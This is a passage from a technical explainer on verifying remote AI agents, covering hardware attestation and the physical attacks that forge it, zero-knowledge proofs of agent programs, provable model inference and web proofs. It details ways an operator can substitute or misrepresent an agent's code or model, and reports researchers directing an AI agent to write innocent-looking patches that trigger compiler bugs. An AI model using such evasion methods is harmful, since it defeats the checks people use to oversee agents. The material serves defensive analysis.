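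4. P′ passes the report to the shop, together with its own public key K′.
5. The shop finds a valid signature, the right measurement and the number it has just sent. It accepts orders signed under K′.

This is a relay attack, and the report is genuine. The random number shows that the report is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. If the hardware instead signs (m, n, H(K)), where K is the public key that P generated, P′ can still forward the report, but it cannot sign anything with the matching private key.

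An encrypted connection needs a similar tie, and it matters which key is used. In TLS 1.3, the protocol behind most secure web connections, a server has a long-lived certificate key that identifies it. For each connection, the client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, while the server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot.

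Many systems put the certificate key in the attestation report. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* why this is weak. An attacker who has copied the certificate key can choose a new y, sign the exchange with the copied key and present genuine evidence about that key. The attacker can then read whatever the client sends, such as the shop's trade price list, and forward it to the real service. The client still gets the right answer, with no sign of the interception.

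The TLSLatch system attests gʸ for the current connection instead. The attacker may have the certificate key but doesn't know the y that the protected machine chose. Client-side software holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, and existing applications need no changes. In tests with a protected server built on chips from the Chinese company Hygon, 1 KB requests finished 56.9% to 65.5% sooner than with a gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

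TLSLatch addresses relay attacks, but its users must trust the TLSLatch software at both ends as well as the hardware maker. Gu and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge the attestation evidence, so TLSLatch offers no protection once an attestation key has leaked.

In a diversion attack, two machines both run P, and the attacker redirects the client's connection from one to the other. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that this is harmful only if the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine, because the same approved program should otherwise be equally trustworthy anywhere. That seems right for a program that treats every request separately, but it is less clear for an agent with memory, since a second copy of P with no record of yesterday's orders might spend the same budget twice.

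### Programs that change after the measurement

An attacker who controls the host may be able to exploit a bug in P after launch, or to change P through something the hardware never measured.

One route is through ACPI tables, which a host gives to a virtual machine to describe its hardware. The tables can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs. In 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated that a malicious host can use these programs to insert code into the operating system if the startup measurement doesn't cover the tables. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists this attack alongside several that exploit flaws in AMD's processors. The 2026 StackWarp attack can corrupt data or redirect a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD has released updates for flaws of this type and raised the version number in attestation reports,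 so a verifier can reject machines that lack the fix.

The measurement can also cover too little of the agent. Intel's older SGX technology protects an enclave, which is a section of a program, while the rest runs on the ordinary operating system. If the firm put only its key and the signing function in an enclave, P and P′ could both call that function, and the attestation report would be the same in either case.

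In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the calling program too. When that program calls the enclave, the Attester Daemon, a background process, hashes the program's code and combines the hash with the verifier's random number. The machine's TPM signs a record of the software that loaded at startup, including the daemon. The enclave puts both pieces of evidence into the certificate it sends to the verifier.

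A dishonest calling program might try to fetch this evidence from an honest machine. To prevent that, the daemon has its own enclave, which encrypts the random number with a key that both enclaves can derive only if they are on the same machine. The main enclave rejects the evidence if the result doesn't match the expected value. Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to check the design against replayed, forged and relayed evidence.

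PRA-TLS narrows the gap between measurement and use by checking the calling program again during operation. But the verifier has to trust the TPM, the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the daemon, whereas SGX was designed to work even on an untrusted operating system. Tamarin's result also assumes that nobody alters the kernel or the daemon after startup. An operator who did so could run P′ and supply the hash of P.

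### Attestation keys taken from the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server, and the equipment is cheap.

| Attack | Hardware attacked | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
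| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | The ability to corrupt or replay protected memory, and on SGX to read and write it freely |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel, the key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from software in a protected virtual machine |

#### Why repeated ciphertext is dangerous

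Current server processors encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same encryption key, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone watching the memory traffic cannot decrypt it directly, but they can see when a value repeats and compare unknown encrypted values with a dictionary of those they have already identified.

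This can be enough to recover a signing key. An Ed25519 signature includes S = r + k·s, in which only r and s are secret. An observer who learns r from one signature can rearrange the equation to find the private number s:

s = (S − r) / k

(The division is modulo the scheme's fixed prime.) The processor works through r in small pieces, and repeated ciphertext can reveal those pieces. Intel's attestation keys use a related scheme, ECDSA, which has the same weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

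Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this problem, because their encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel switched to deterministic encryption when it increased protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and that it cannot fix the problem on existing processors with a microcode update.

#### What the attacks achieved

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device only observes memory traffic and can be built from second-hand parts. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with the stolen key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the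 attack takes under 45 minutes. It adds that the researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and received the seed for its secrets.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of only observing it. The researchers explain in The Hacker News (2025) that their device behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks. Once switched on, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. A report made at startup would be genuine, but it would no longer reliably show what the machine was doing. According to KU Leuven, the attack works despite the software fixes Intel and AMD introduced after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024.

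TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with the fully trusted status "UpToDate". Intel's system uses that key to certify attestation keys, so the researchers could certify their own keys and sign reports with any contents. In the laptop example, the attacker could run P′ on an unprotected computer and sign a report containing the measurement of P and the hash of K′. Including the key's hash in the report would not protect the shop, because the attacker chooses both the key and the report's contents.

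The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TEEs. They ran a language-model interface and a service for hosting notebooks (documents that contain runnable code) without any TEE protection. They used a forged Intel report for the processor and, for the GPU, passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The workload passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation. The forged processor report made this relay possible because no genuine protected software was running to check which GPU the machine was using.

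On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptography library inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Theft of a program's signing key would still be a serious problem for the shop, because an attacker could leave P running, obtain a truthful report about it, copy P's private key from memory and use it with P′ elsewhere.

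#### Intel's and AMD's response

Intel and AMD both place these attacks outside what their products promise to stop. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect integrity. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors offers more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the same position, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it did not plan any mitigations.

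The companies had published these limits years earlier, and a customer of a large cloud company can reasonably rely on that company's guards. The limits are much harder to accept when the server's owner is the one under suspicion. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs a chip from who secures it, but whoever runs a chip can usually access its memory. Chuang and colleagues make a similar complaint about blockchain projects that use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting operators.

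### An AMD secret extracted by software alone

Shen and Qin's attack, published in May 2026, requires full control of the host's software and the ability to change its firmware, both of which a cloud company normally has. It does not require physical access to the server. They tested it on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD designed these chips so that breaking old firmware would not compromise reports from newer firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and a different attestation key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the chip makes a secret for version v by hashing the root seed repeatedly:

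secret(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

Firmware at version 10 receives secret(10). It can hash this once more to get secret(9), but it cannot reverse the hash to get secret(11). This protection fails if an attacker gets the root seed, because the attacker can then compute the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed. With it, an attacker can sign a report that shows the newest firmware and any measurement, even if the machine runs old firmware. Installing AMD's updates therefore does not restore trust in that chip's reports. Shen and Qin do not claim to have broken later chip generations.

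AMD issued a security notice about the first part of the attack, which gives the attacker control of the chip's security processor. AMD's internal expert saw no need to act on the second part, which extracts the seed, because it depends on the first, and the first exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But that flaw is in startup code that nobody can change after manufacture, and disclosing it does not make it harder to exploit. A cautious verifier would refuse reports from Milan processors when much is at stake.

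### Proving who controls the machine

If physical access is the danger, a verifier may want to know who has the machine. According to the Ritual developer's post, when it was written, reports from Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines carried no Google signature tying them to its data centres. Google publishes the firmware, so someone could run it on suitable hardware in a basement and produce a report that looked the same.

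Sakurai's TEE Anchor, from September 2026, adds this missing evidence. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier runs the usual attestation checks, then compares the identifier in the hardware evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker who has extracted a key from a processor at home can still sign false measurements, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation has not certified.

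The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX, not counting the time to produce and send the report. The prototype also supports AMD's and Arm's technologies, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator. Sakurai presents the system as a defence against physical attacks, including relays and diversions to a machine the attacker can open.

Anyone relying on the certificate must now trust the organisation to keep intruders away from its machines and to buy them through reliable suppliers. If the design firm signs certificates for its own office computers, the shop learns little, because it suspects the firm itself. A certificate from the cloud company would be more useful.

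TEE Anchor is a weaker defence against attacks like Shen and Qin's. Sakurai assumes that verifiers can detect known flaws from the attestation report, but on AMD's Milan processors the attacker can forge the firmware version. If an insider extracted the seed from a certified machine, reports forged with that seed would contain the right identifier. If the organisation discovered the extraction, it could revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for AMD.

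Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way but cover only SGX and TDX. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or another party, such as a fleet manager, can sign it, and the verifier must trust whoever does. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum post by Intel moderator Benny_Intel, announces the first version of a tool that extracts the machine identifiers.

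Each endorsement needs a start and end date. Intel's software sets a lifetime of five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend keeping it short because the format has no built-in way to withdraw an endorsement. If a company sold a server two years into a five-year endorsement, the endorsement could remain valid for three more. The Ritual developer notes that an SGX factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes old endorsements useless, but the seller has to remember to do the reset.

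### A guarded data centre and an operator's home

The same post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance. It estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once the attacker reaches the machine. An insider would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. An anonymous operator at home can take as long as necessary with nobody watching.

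A report from the operator's home therefore offers little protection against the operator. Equipment costing $1,000 is a small expense when the agent is entrusted with $40,000, and the operator can use an extracted key to sign many false reports until verifiers stop accepting it. The attack may not be worthwhile for a small job alone, but the shop cannot know how many other victims the operator will spread the cost across.

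Blockchain networks have mostly reached the same conclusion. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission rules or added them. The post's advice largely amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon for physical security, but the providers do not also have to vouch for the program. If the design firm rents a protected server in a guarded data centre, its staff cannot reach the memory, so the firm would need help from somebody inside to pass P′ off as P by one of the physical attacks.

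Using several independent operators can reduce reliance on one provider for checking results. If a neutral arbitrator ran on five machines with different operators, one honest machine could expose a false ruling, as long as the program always gave the same answer to the same inputs. But each machine would also hold a copy of any confidential evidence, so an attacker would need to break into only one to read it.

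## Can a cryptographic proof of execution replace trusted hardware?

An attestation report from an anonymous operator's home server is weak evidence because the operator can open the server and extract its keys. A proof of execution does not depend on who controls the machine. The operator runs P in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is ordinary software, and the zkVM produces a mathematical proof that this exact program gave this output. The shop can check the proof on any computer. It no longer has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, but it must trust the zkVM's design.

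### From a run to a proof

Cryptographers call whoever runs the zkVM the prover, which here means the operator or the host. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, explain how current zkVMs work. In outline:

1. A compiler turns P into instructions for a simple processor design, usually RISC-V. A short value called the program commitment, C, fixes those exact instructions.
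2. The zkVM runs P and records every step in a table called the trace. Each row holds one instruction and the values it used.
3. A set of equations, called constraints, describes what each kind of instruction must do.
4. The prover makes a short proof that the whole table satisfies the constraints.
5. The verifier checks the proof against C, the public inputs and the output, without running P or seeing the table.

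For an addition in row i, the constraint is

result[i] = a[i] + b[i] (mod 2^32)

because the processor's registers hold 32 bits. P's spending limit becomes a comparison in another row. If the price is $2,400, the comparison gives "too high" and P places no order. A prover who changes that result breaks the constraint for comparisons. Changing the price in that row to $1,400 breaks the constraints that link it to the price P writes in the order.

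The table can have millions of rows, and the proof has to be much shorter. Roughly speaking, the prover treats each column as the values of a polynomial and publishes hashes that prevent later changes. If every constraint holds, certain combinations of these polynomials are equal everywhere. One false row makes them different, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier can compare them at a random point. If d is about a million (2^20) and there are 2^124 possible points, a false table passes with a probability of about 2^20 / 2^124 = 2^−104. The random points come from hashing what the prover has already published, so the prover can make the proof without the verifier's help and send it with the order.

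### What does the proof say about P?

Lin and colleagues define the relation that the proof establishes:

P(public input, private input) = y and Commit(P) = C

where y is the output. Suppose a thief has the firm's signing key and wants to order a $2,400 laptop. P never outputs such an order, so the thief would have to prove a false statement. The thief can run P′ in a zkVM and get a genuine proof, but its commitment is Commit(P′), which differs from C, so the shop's check fails. The signing key does not appear in the relation and is no help to the thief. The same reasoning applies to the operator, provided that C, like a reference value, comes from somebody else.

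The private input lets the firm keep its prompts and purchasing strategy from the shop. This answers the objection that a shop rerunning P itself would learn how much the firm was prepared to pay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the cryptocurrency world often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short, so the firm should check that its zkVM hides private inputs.

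But the prover chooses the private input. If the spending limit were part of that input, the operator could set it to $5,000 and still get a valid proof, because the proof shows only that some private input produces this output. To prevent this, the firm could publish a hash of its configuration in advance, and P could check that the private configuration matches the hash.

The prover can also see everything P handles in a zkVM. A TEE can generate a signing key that even its operator cannot read, so the shop checks one attestation report and then relies on ordinary signatures. If P generated a key in a zkVM, the prover could read it and use it with P′. Each order therefore needs its own proof, so the computation required for a proof matters much more than that required for an attestation report.

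### BAID: the program as part of the agent's name

BAID (Binding Agent ID), which Lin and colleagues proposed in December 2025, builds the agent's identifier from the program commitment C, a readable name, the user's identifier and a hash of the agent's profile. The profile is a file with the agent's rules, its security policies and data about its owner's face.

The owner registers the agent on a blockchain. First, an identity check confirms that the owner is a real person or organisation without publishing their identity. The owner then creates a record for the agent that includes C, the profile hash and the agent's network address. The owner can change the record later, but the blockchain keeps the time and version of each change. A shop owner who changed the sales agent's program to raise prices would have to register the new program's commitment publicly or run it without valid proofs.

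When the agent authenticates itself, it goes through three phases:

1. *Operator.* A camera photographs the operator, and a neural network turns the face into a list of 128 numbers, v. The profile holds a similar list, w, from registration. The zkVM proves that the two are close enough:

(v · w) / (|v| |w|) ≥ τ

The left side is 1 when the lists are identical, and τ is the required similarity.

2. *Configuration.* The zkVM hashes the profile and proves that the result matches the hash on the blockchain.
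3. *Turns.* In each turn, the agent receives a message, asks the language model what to do, uses a tool and updates its record of the conversation. The zkVM proves the agent's part of this. The model runs elsewhere, and BAID uses a method called zkTLS to show that its reply is genuine.

The agent also presents a credential, signed by its owner, that states what it may do.

While making each new proof, the zkVM verifies the previous one, and if that check fails, it cannot complete the new proof. This is called recursive proving. The shop only has to check the last proof, and nobody can remove or reorder turns without being detected. If the operator cut out the turn in which P compared the price with the limit, the next turn would not match the state before it.

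### What the prototype cost

Lin and colleagues built a prototype with the RISC Zero zkVM and ran it on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Phase | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
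| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Proving took roughly 2,000 times as long as running the program. The whole session needed about 162 seconds of proving, though a faster computer could cut most of that time. A wait of nearly three minutes is acceptable for a $40,000 job from an anonymous operator, the case in which attestation is weakest, but it would be very slow for two agents that exchange dozens of messages to agree on a price.

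The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the proofs. According to its appendix, the size is constant at 150 to 250 KB, however many turns there are. In the table, each phase adds about 250 KB, and only the first proof falls within that range. At that rate, a session of 100 turns would end with a proof of about 25 MB. The proofs probably grow because the prototype used RISC Zero's "composite" format, which keeps the earlier proofs alongside the new one. RISC Zero can compress them into a single proof of fixed size, but this takes extra proving time that the table doesn't include.

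These experiments measured only overhead. Lin and colleagues argue from BAID's design that it resists code substitution, replayed messages and false data, but they did not try any attacks on the prototype.

### What can a dishonest host still do?

The proof shows that a computation was done correctly, but not what else the machine dealing with the shop is running. A host can run P in the zkVM to obtain a valid proof while P′ reads the same messages and copies the shop's trade price list. Song (2026) states in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof in a related system shows possession of a correct record of the computation, whichever processor did the work. A TEE, by contrast, prevents the host from reading the price list if the shop's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE.

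Recursive proofs establish the order of turns within one chain, but the operator can branch the chain. The operator of an arbitration agent, for example, can reject the model's ruling, return to the state before it and ask again. Both rulings have valid proofs, but the operator publishes only the second. Requiring the agent to log every state publicly would reveal the branch if both rulings were logged, but the operator could still discard the first ruling before logging it.

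BAID also lacks a fresh challenge. The public inputs that Lin and colleagues list include the similarity threshold, the user's identifier, values from the blockchain and the previous proof, but no random number from the verifier. Their defence against replay works within a chain, where a repeated turn does not match the state before it, but somebody could still copy a whole chain from last week and present it to another shop. Challenge-response prevents this if P puts the shop's random number and name in the public output alongside the order. Song puts a number chosen by the client into the proved statement for this reason. A shop using BAID could include a random number in its message to the agent, since messages are inputs to a turn, but it would have to require the output to repeat that number. With the prototype, the shop would then wait about 40 seconds for each answer.

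The face check is weaker still, because both lists of numbers are private inputs and the prover can enter the same list twice. The similarity is then 1, and the proof is valid even though nobody stood in front of a camera. Requiring the stored list to come from the profile on the blockchain record wouldn't help much, because a host that has the profile can copy the list from it. The paper's threat model allows the attacker to control the machine, so it covers this attack.

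The proof covers only the comparison, not the camera or the neural network. A camera that signed each picture together with a number from the verifier would make cheating harder. But the shop would then have to trust the camera's hardware, which using a proof was meant to avoid.

All of this assumes that the shop demands a proof. If it also accepts orders with only a signature, a thief can run P′ and leave out the proof. The shop must refuse such orders even when the agent says its prover is temporarily down.

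### How reliable are zkVMs?

The guarantee also fails if the constraints are wrong. If one is missing, a dishonest prover may be able to produce a proof of a run that never happened, and that proof will pass the same check as an honest one.

Wen and colleagues give an example from a zkVM called OpenVM. It splits certain 12-bit numbers into two pieces, so that 4,095 becomes

255 + 15 × 256 = 4,095

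The second piece should never exceed 15, but OpenVM did not check this. A prover could replace the 15 with 31:

255 + 31 × 256 = 8,191

The pieces still satisfied the equation for combining them, and the zkVM would calculate with 8,191 instead of the program's 4,095. Running ordinary programs doesn't reveal such a bug, because an honest prover always uses the right pieces. A tester has to tamper with the trace and check whether it still satisfies the constraints.

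*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One, in RISC Zero, earned a $50,000 bounty, although experts had already audited the software. In 2026, Wen and colleagues tested the same six systems with a tool that concentrates on edge cases such as division by zero. It found 14 new bugs, which the developers have fixed. Of 37 known bugs, it detected 25, while Arguzz detected five. It did worst on SP1 (two of nine) and RISC Zero (one of five), so it probably leaves bugs undiscovered in the zkVM that BAID uses.

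Wen and colleagues estimate that SP1, one of these systems, already secures over $5.5 billion. In September 2026, a forged withdrawal cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) report in *Proving the Wrong Program* that Payy's own code was correct and the fault was in the underlying proof system.

Developers can correct a missing constraint with a software update, but Intel cannot stop the hardware attacks this way because it cannot change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold. After the update, the shop must reject proofs from the old version, and it cannot be sure that the proofs it accepted earlier were valid.

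#### A correct proof of a badly compiled program

The program commitment fixes the compiled instructions, not the source code that people review. If the compiler makes a mistake, a faultless zkVM will correctly prove the execution of the wrong program. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler bugs that affect programs in Rust, the usual language for zkVMs, and built a small test program for each. Of these programs, 48 gave a wrong output on SP1 and 46 on Jolt, another zkVM.

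Such accidents seem to be rare in real projects. The researchers took 13 programs from ten SP1 projects and compiled them with and without the bugs that had worked on SP1. The two versions were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons. In the rest, the code was equivalent or gave the same results on every input they tried.

Deliberate attacks are more worrying. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to patch 20 SP1 projects. Each patch had to look like an ordinary improvement and be correct in the source code, but trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 projects, at a typical cost of about $40 each. In four cases the compiled program gave a wrong output, and in eight it failed on a valid input. One patched program proves which edits somebody made to a signed photograph. With the faulty compiler, it could present the original photo as the darkened version.

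This is easier than Ken Thompson's attack because the attacker only needs to know about a bug in the compiler, not alter the compiler. A patch to P could leave the $1,500 limit in the source but trigger the bug, so that the compiled program sometimes ignores the limit. As with Thompson's attack, rebuilding P with the same compiler would not reveal this.

### Can the proof include the language model?

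BAID's zkVM proves what the agent does with the model's reply but not how the model produced it. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues judged that proofs of this kind suited local tools and small models, but that proving a model with billions of parameters still took far too much computation. Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and the model uses billions of them repeatedly to produce a single reply. A general-purpose zkVM would have to record and prove every instruction, so researchers build special proof systems for the mathematics that language models use.

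Cryptographic proofs of execution have improved quickly. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, prove an agent's whole transcript at once instead of making a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word). With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, proving a 512-token transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, 767 times faster than an earlier system. They also proved a coding assistant's complete run, including its tool calls, in 99.74 seconds, and could check the proof in 0.28 seconds.

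By November 2026, researchers could prove the output of much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models with about 32 billion parameters and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A customer could then detect if a routing service had secretly switched to a cheaper model.

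| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion in use for each token |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
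| What one proof checks | Every token of the reply and where it stopped | One token by default |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes |

Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across other published systems. One of these, DeepProve, slows a model down by a factor of between 24 and about 1,000 (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026, *DeepProve*).

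The two systems also differ in what they prove, which matters as much as speed. FlashProve's default proof shows that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve will also accept a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices a model makes when it doesn't always pick the most likely token. Those choices come from a seed, a starting number that forms part of the proved statement. If the two sides in the arbitration case chose the seed, the operator could not get a different ruling by asking the same model the same question again.

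#### Is the proved model the one that customers use?

Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once. Sable and FlashProve prove the execution of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with one exact answer. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on the two benchmarks tested, so many of the differences may be harmless. But a provider must serve the whole-number version, or the proof will be about a model its customers aren't using.

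Song avoids this by checking randomly chosen parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation and allowing for rounding, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could do almost half of the calculation wrongly and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that swaps the whole model or simplifies it throughout, since either change affects most of the calculation. Stricter settings need more samples, which makes proving slower. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof with a lighter set of samples took 450 seconds of processor time.

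Other researchers also save time by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for a model with 70 billion parameters, although that result comes from a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a sampling method with an older system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The sampling method committed to the entire calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and could then open any part of it almost at once, but its proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 KB for the older system.

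#### Who chose the weights?

If the weights are a private input, the prover can choose them, just as BAID's prover can choose the face data. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. A proof may show only that some set of weights, in a model of the advertised design, gives this output. A dishonest provider can then use weights that make most of the calculation trivial and pass off a much smaller computation as the full model.

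A commitment published before the customer asks a question rules out weights invented afterwards, but the customer still needs to know that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. The customer can easily check this for an open-weight model under Sable, because anyone can compute the commitment from the published file. For a secret model, the customer has to rely on the provider or an auditor to say which model the commitment belongs to. Sable isn't suitable for secret models anyway, since Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights.

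The design firm could not make such a proof for its own agent if somebody else owns the model, because the firm doesn't have the weights. But if the shop cares only about the $1,500 limit, the proof needs to cover only a few lines of P, not the model.

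## How can the remote models and services an agent calls be checked?

When the model is remote, an operator who runs the agent's program P in a zkVM can make up the model's reply, and the proof will still correctly show that P processed it. This matters most for an agent whose own program does very little. For example, an arbitration agent might just send both sides' evidence to a remote model and publish the answer, so a proof of its program doesn't cover how the model reached the ruling.

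The losing side in a dispute would want evidence that the ruling came from the model provider's server and that the server ran the model the operator advertises. Web proofs can show which server sent a reply, but showing which model wrote it is much harder.

### Why a recorded connection proves nothing

Once the provider's server has proved its identity, both sides of a TLS connection protect their messages with keys that they share. Each message carries a short tag:

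tag = MAC(shared key, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) resembles a signature, except that the same key makes the tag and checks it. An operator who receives a ruling for the seller can therefore write one for the buyer and compute a valid tag for it. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that a recording of the connection convinces only the operator. The provider could sign its replies instead, but then every service would have to change its software, and each would decide which data its customers could prove to others.

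### How a web proof works

A web proof solves this by withholding part of the key from the operator until it is too late to forge anything. The best-known protocol is TLSNotary. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, describe its aim as proving where data came from without needing permission from the server or changes to the server. People often call such methods zkTLS.

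TLSNotary adds another party, the notary. The operator and the notary use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. In outline:

1. The operator's machine contacts the model provider. The operator and the notary jointly act as the client, and each gets only a share of the session keys.
2. They jointly encrypt the request. The notary sees neither the prompt nor the API key.
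3. The encrypted reply arrives. The operator cannot replace it, because making a valid tag takes both shares.
4. The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. A commitment, like a hash, fixes the data without revealing it.
5. The operator reads the reply and later reveals chosen parts of the exchange, such as the ruling, while hiding the API key.
6. The verifier checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate, and that the revealed parts match the commitments.

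This looks like an ordinary connection to the provider. According to TLSNotary, the notary learns the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. TLSNotary also warns on its website that the joint computation uses orders of magnitude more bandwidth than the data itself. The operator can also prove something about a value without revealing it. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation task force on privacy, gives account balances as an example. The design firm could prove it has at least $1,380 in the bank without showing how much.

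An operator who reveals only part of a reply can cheat. Suppose the model writes, "The laptop was faulty, but the buyer had accepted this in writing, so the seller wins." The operator could reveal the first four words and hide the rest. The DECO paper calls this a context-integrity attack. To prevent it, the model should put its ruling in a labelled field, and the operator should have to prove that the revealed text is the full content of that field.

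The verifier can act as the notary itself. It then doesn't have to trust anyone else to witness the connection, but it must be online for every call the agent makes. An outside notary removes the need for the verifier to be online, but a notary that colludes with the operator can sign a conversation that never took place. TLSNotary (2023) notes that a verifier can demand statements from several notaries, so that only one of them has to be honest.

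TLSNotary is still in development. In a 2026 roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that develops it, planned the first production-ready release for the second half of that year and listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused. Without TLS 1.3 support, TLSNotary works only with servers that still accept the older TLS 1.2.

### Sending requests through a TEE

A TEE proxy is a faster alternative. A small program in a TEE opens the connection to the provider, passes the request and reply along, and signs a record of both. The verifier checks an attestation report to confirm that the approved proxy made the record. If P runs in a TEE and its connections end inside it, P can do the same job.

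The proxy handles everything in readable form, including the prompt and the API key. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory could steal them, and one who extracts the TEE's keys could also forge records. With a web proof, a dishonest notary could help forge a conversation but couldn't read a real one. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend TEE proxies for public data such as market prices, and web proofs for calls that contain secrets.

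### VET: one document and many kinds of proof

Grigor and colleagues combine these methods in a framework called VET (Verifiable Execution Traces). Its central piece, the Agent Identity Document, lists the agent's model and tools. For each, it gives the server's address, hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies, and the method for checking the exchange, including any notary's public key. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so an operator who names a different model or notary gets a different identifier.

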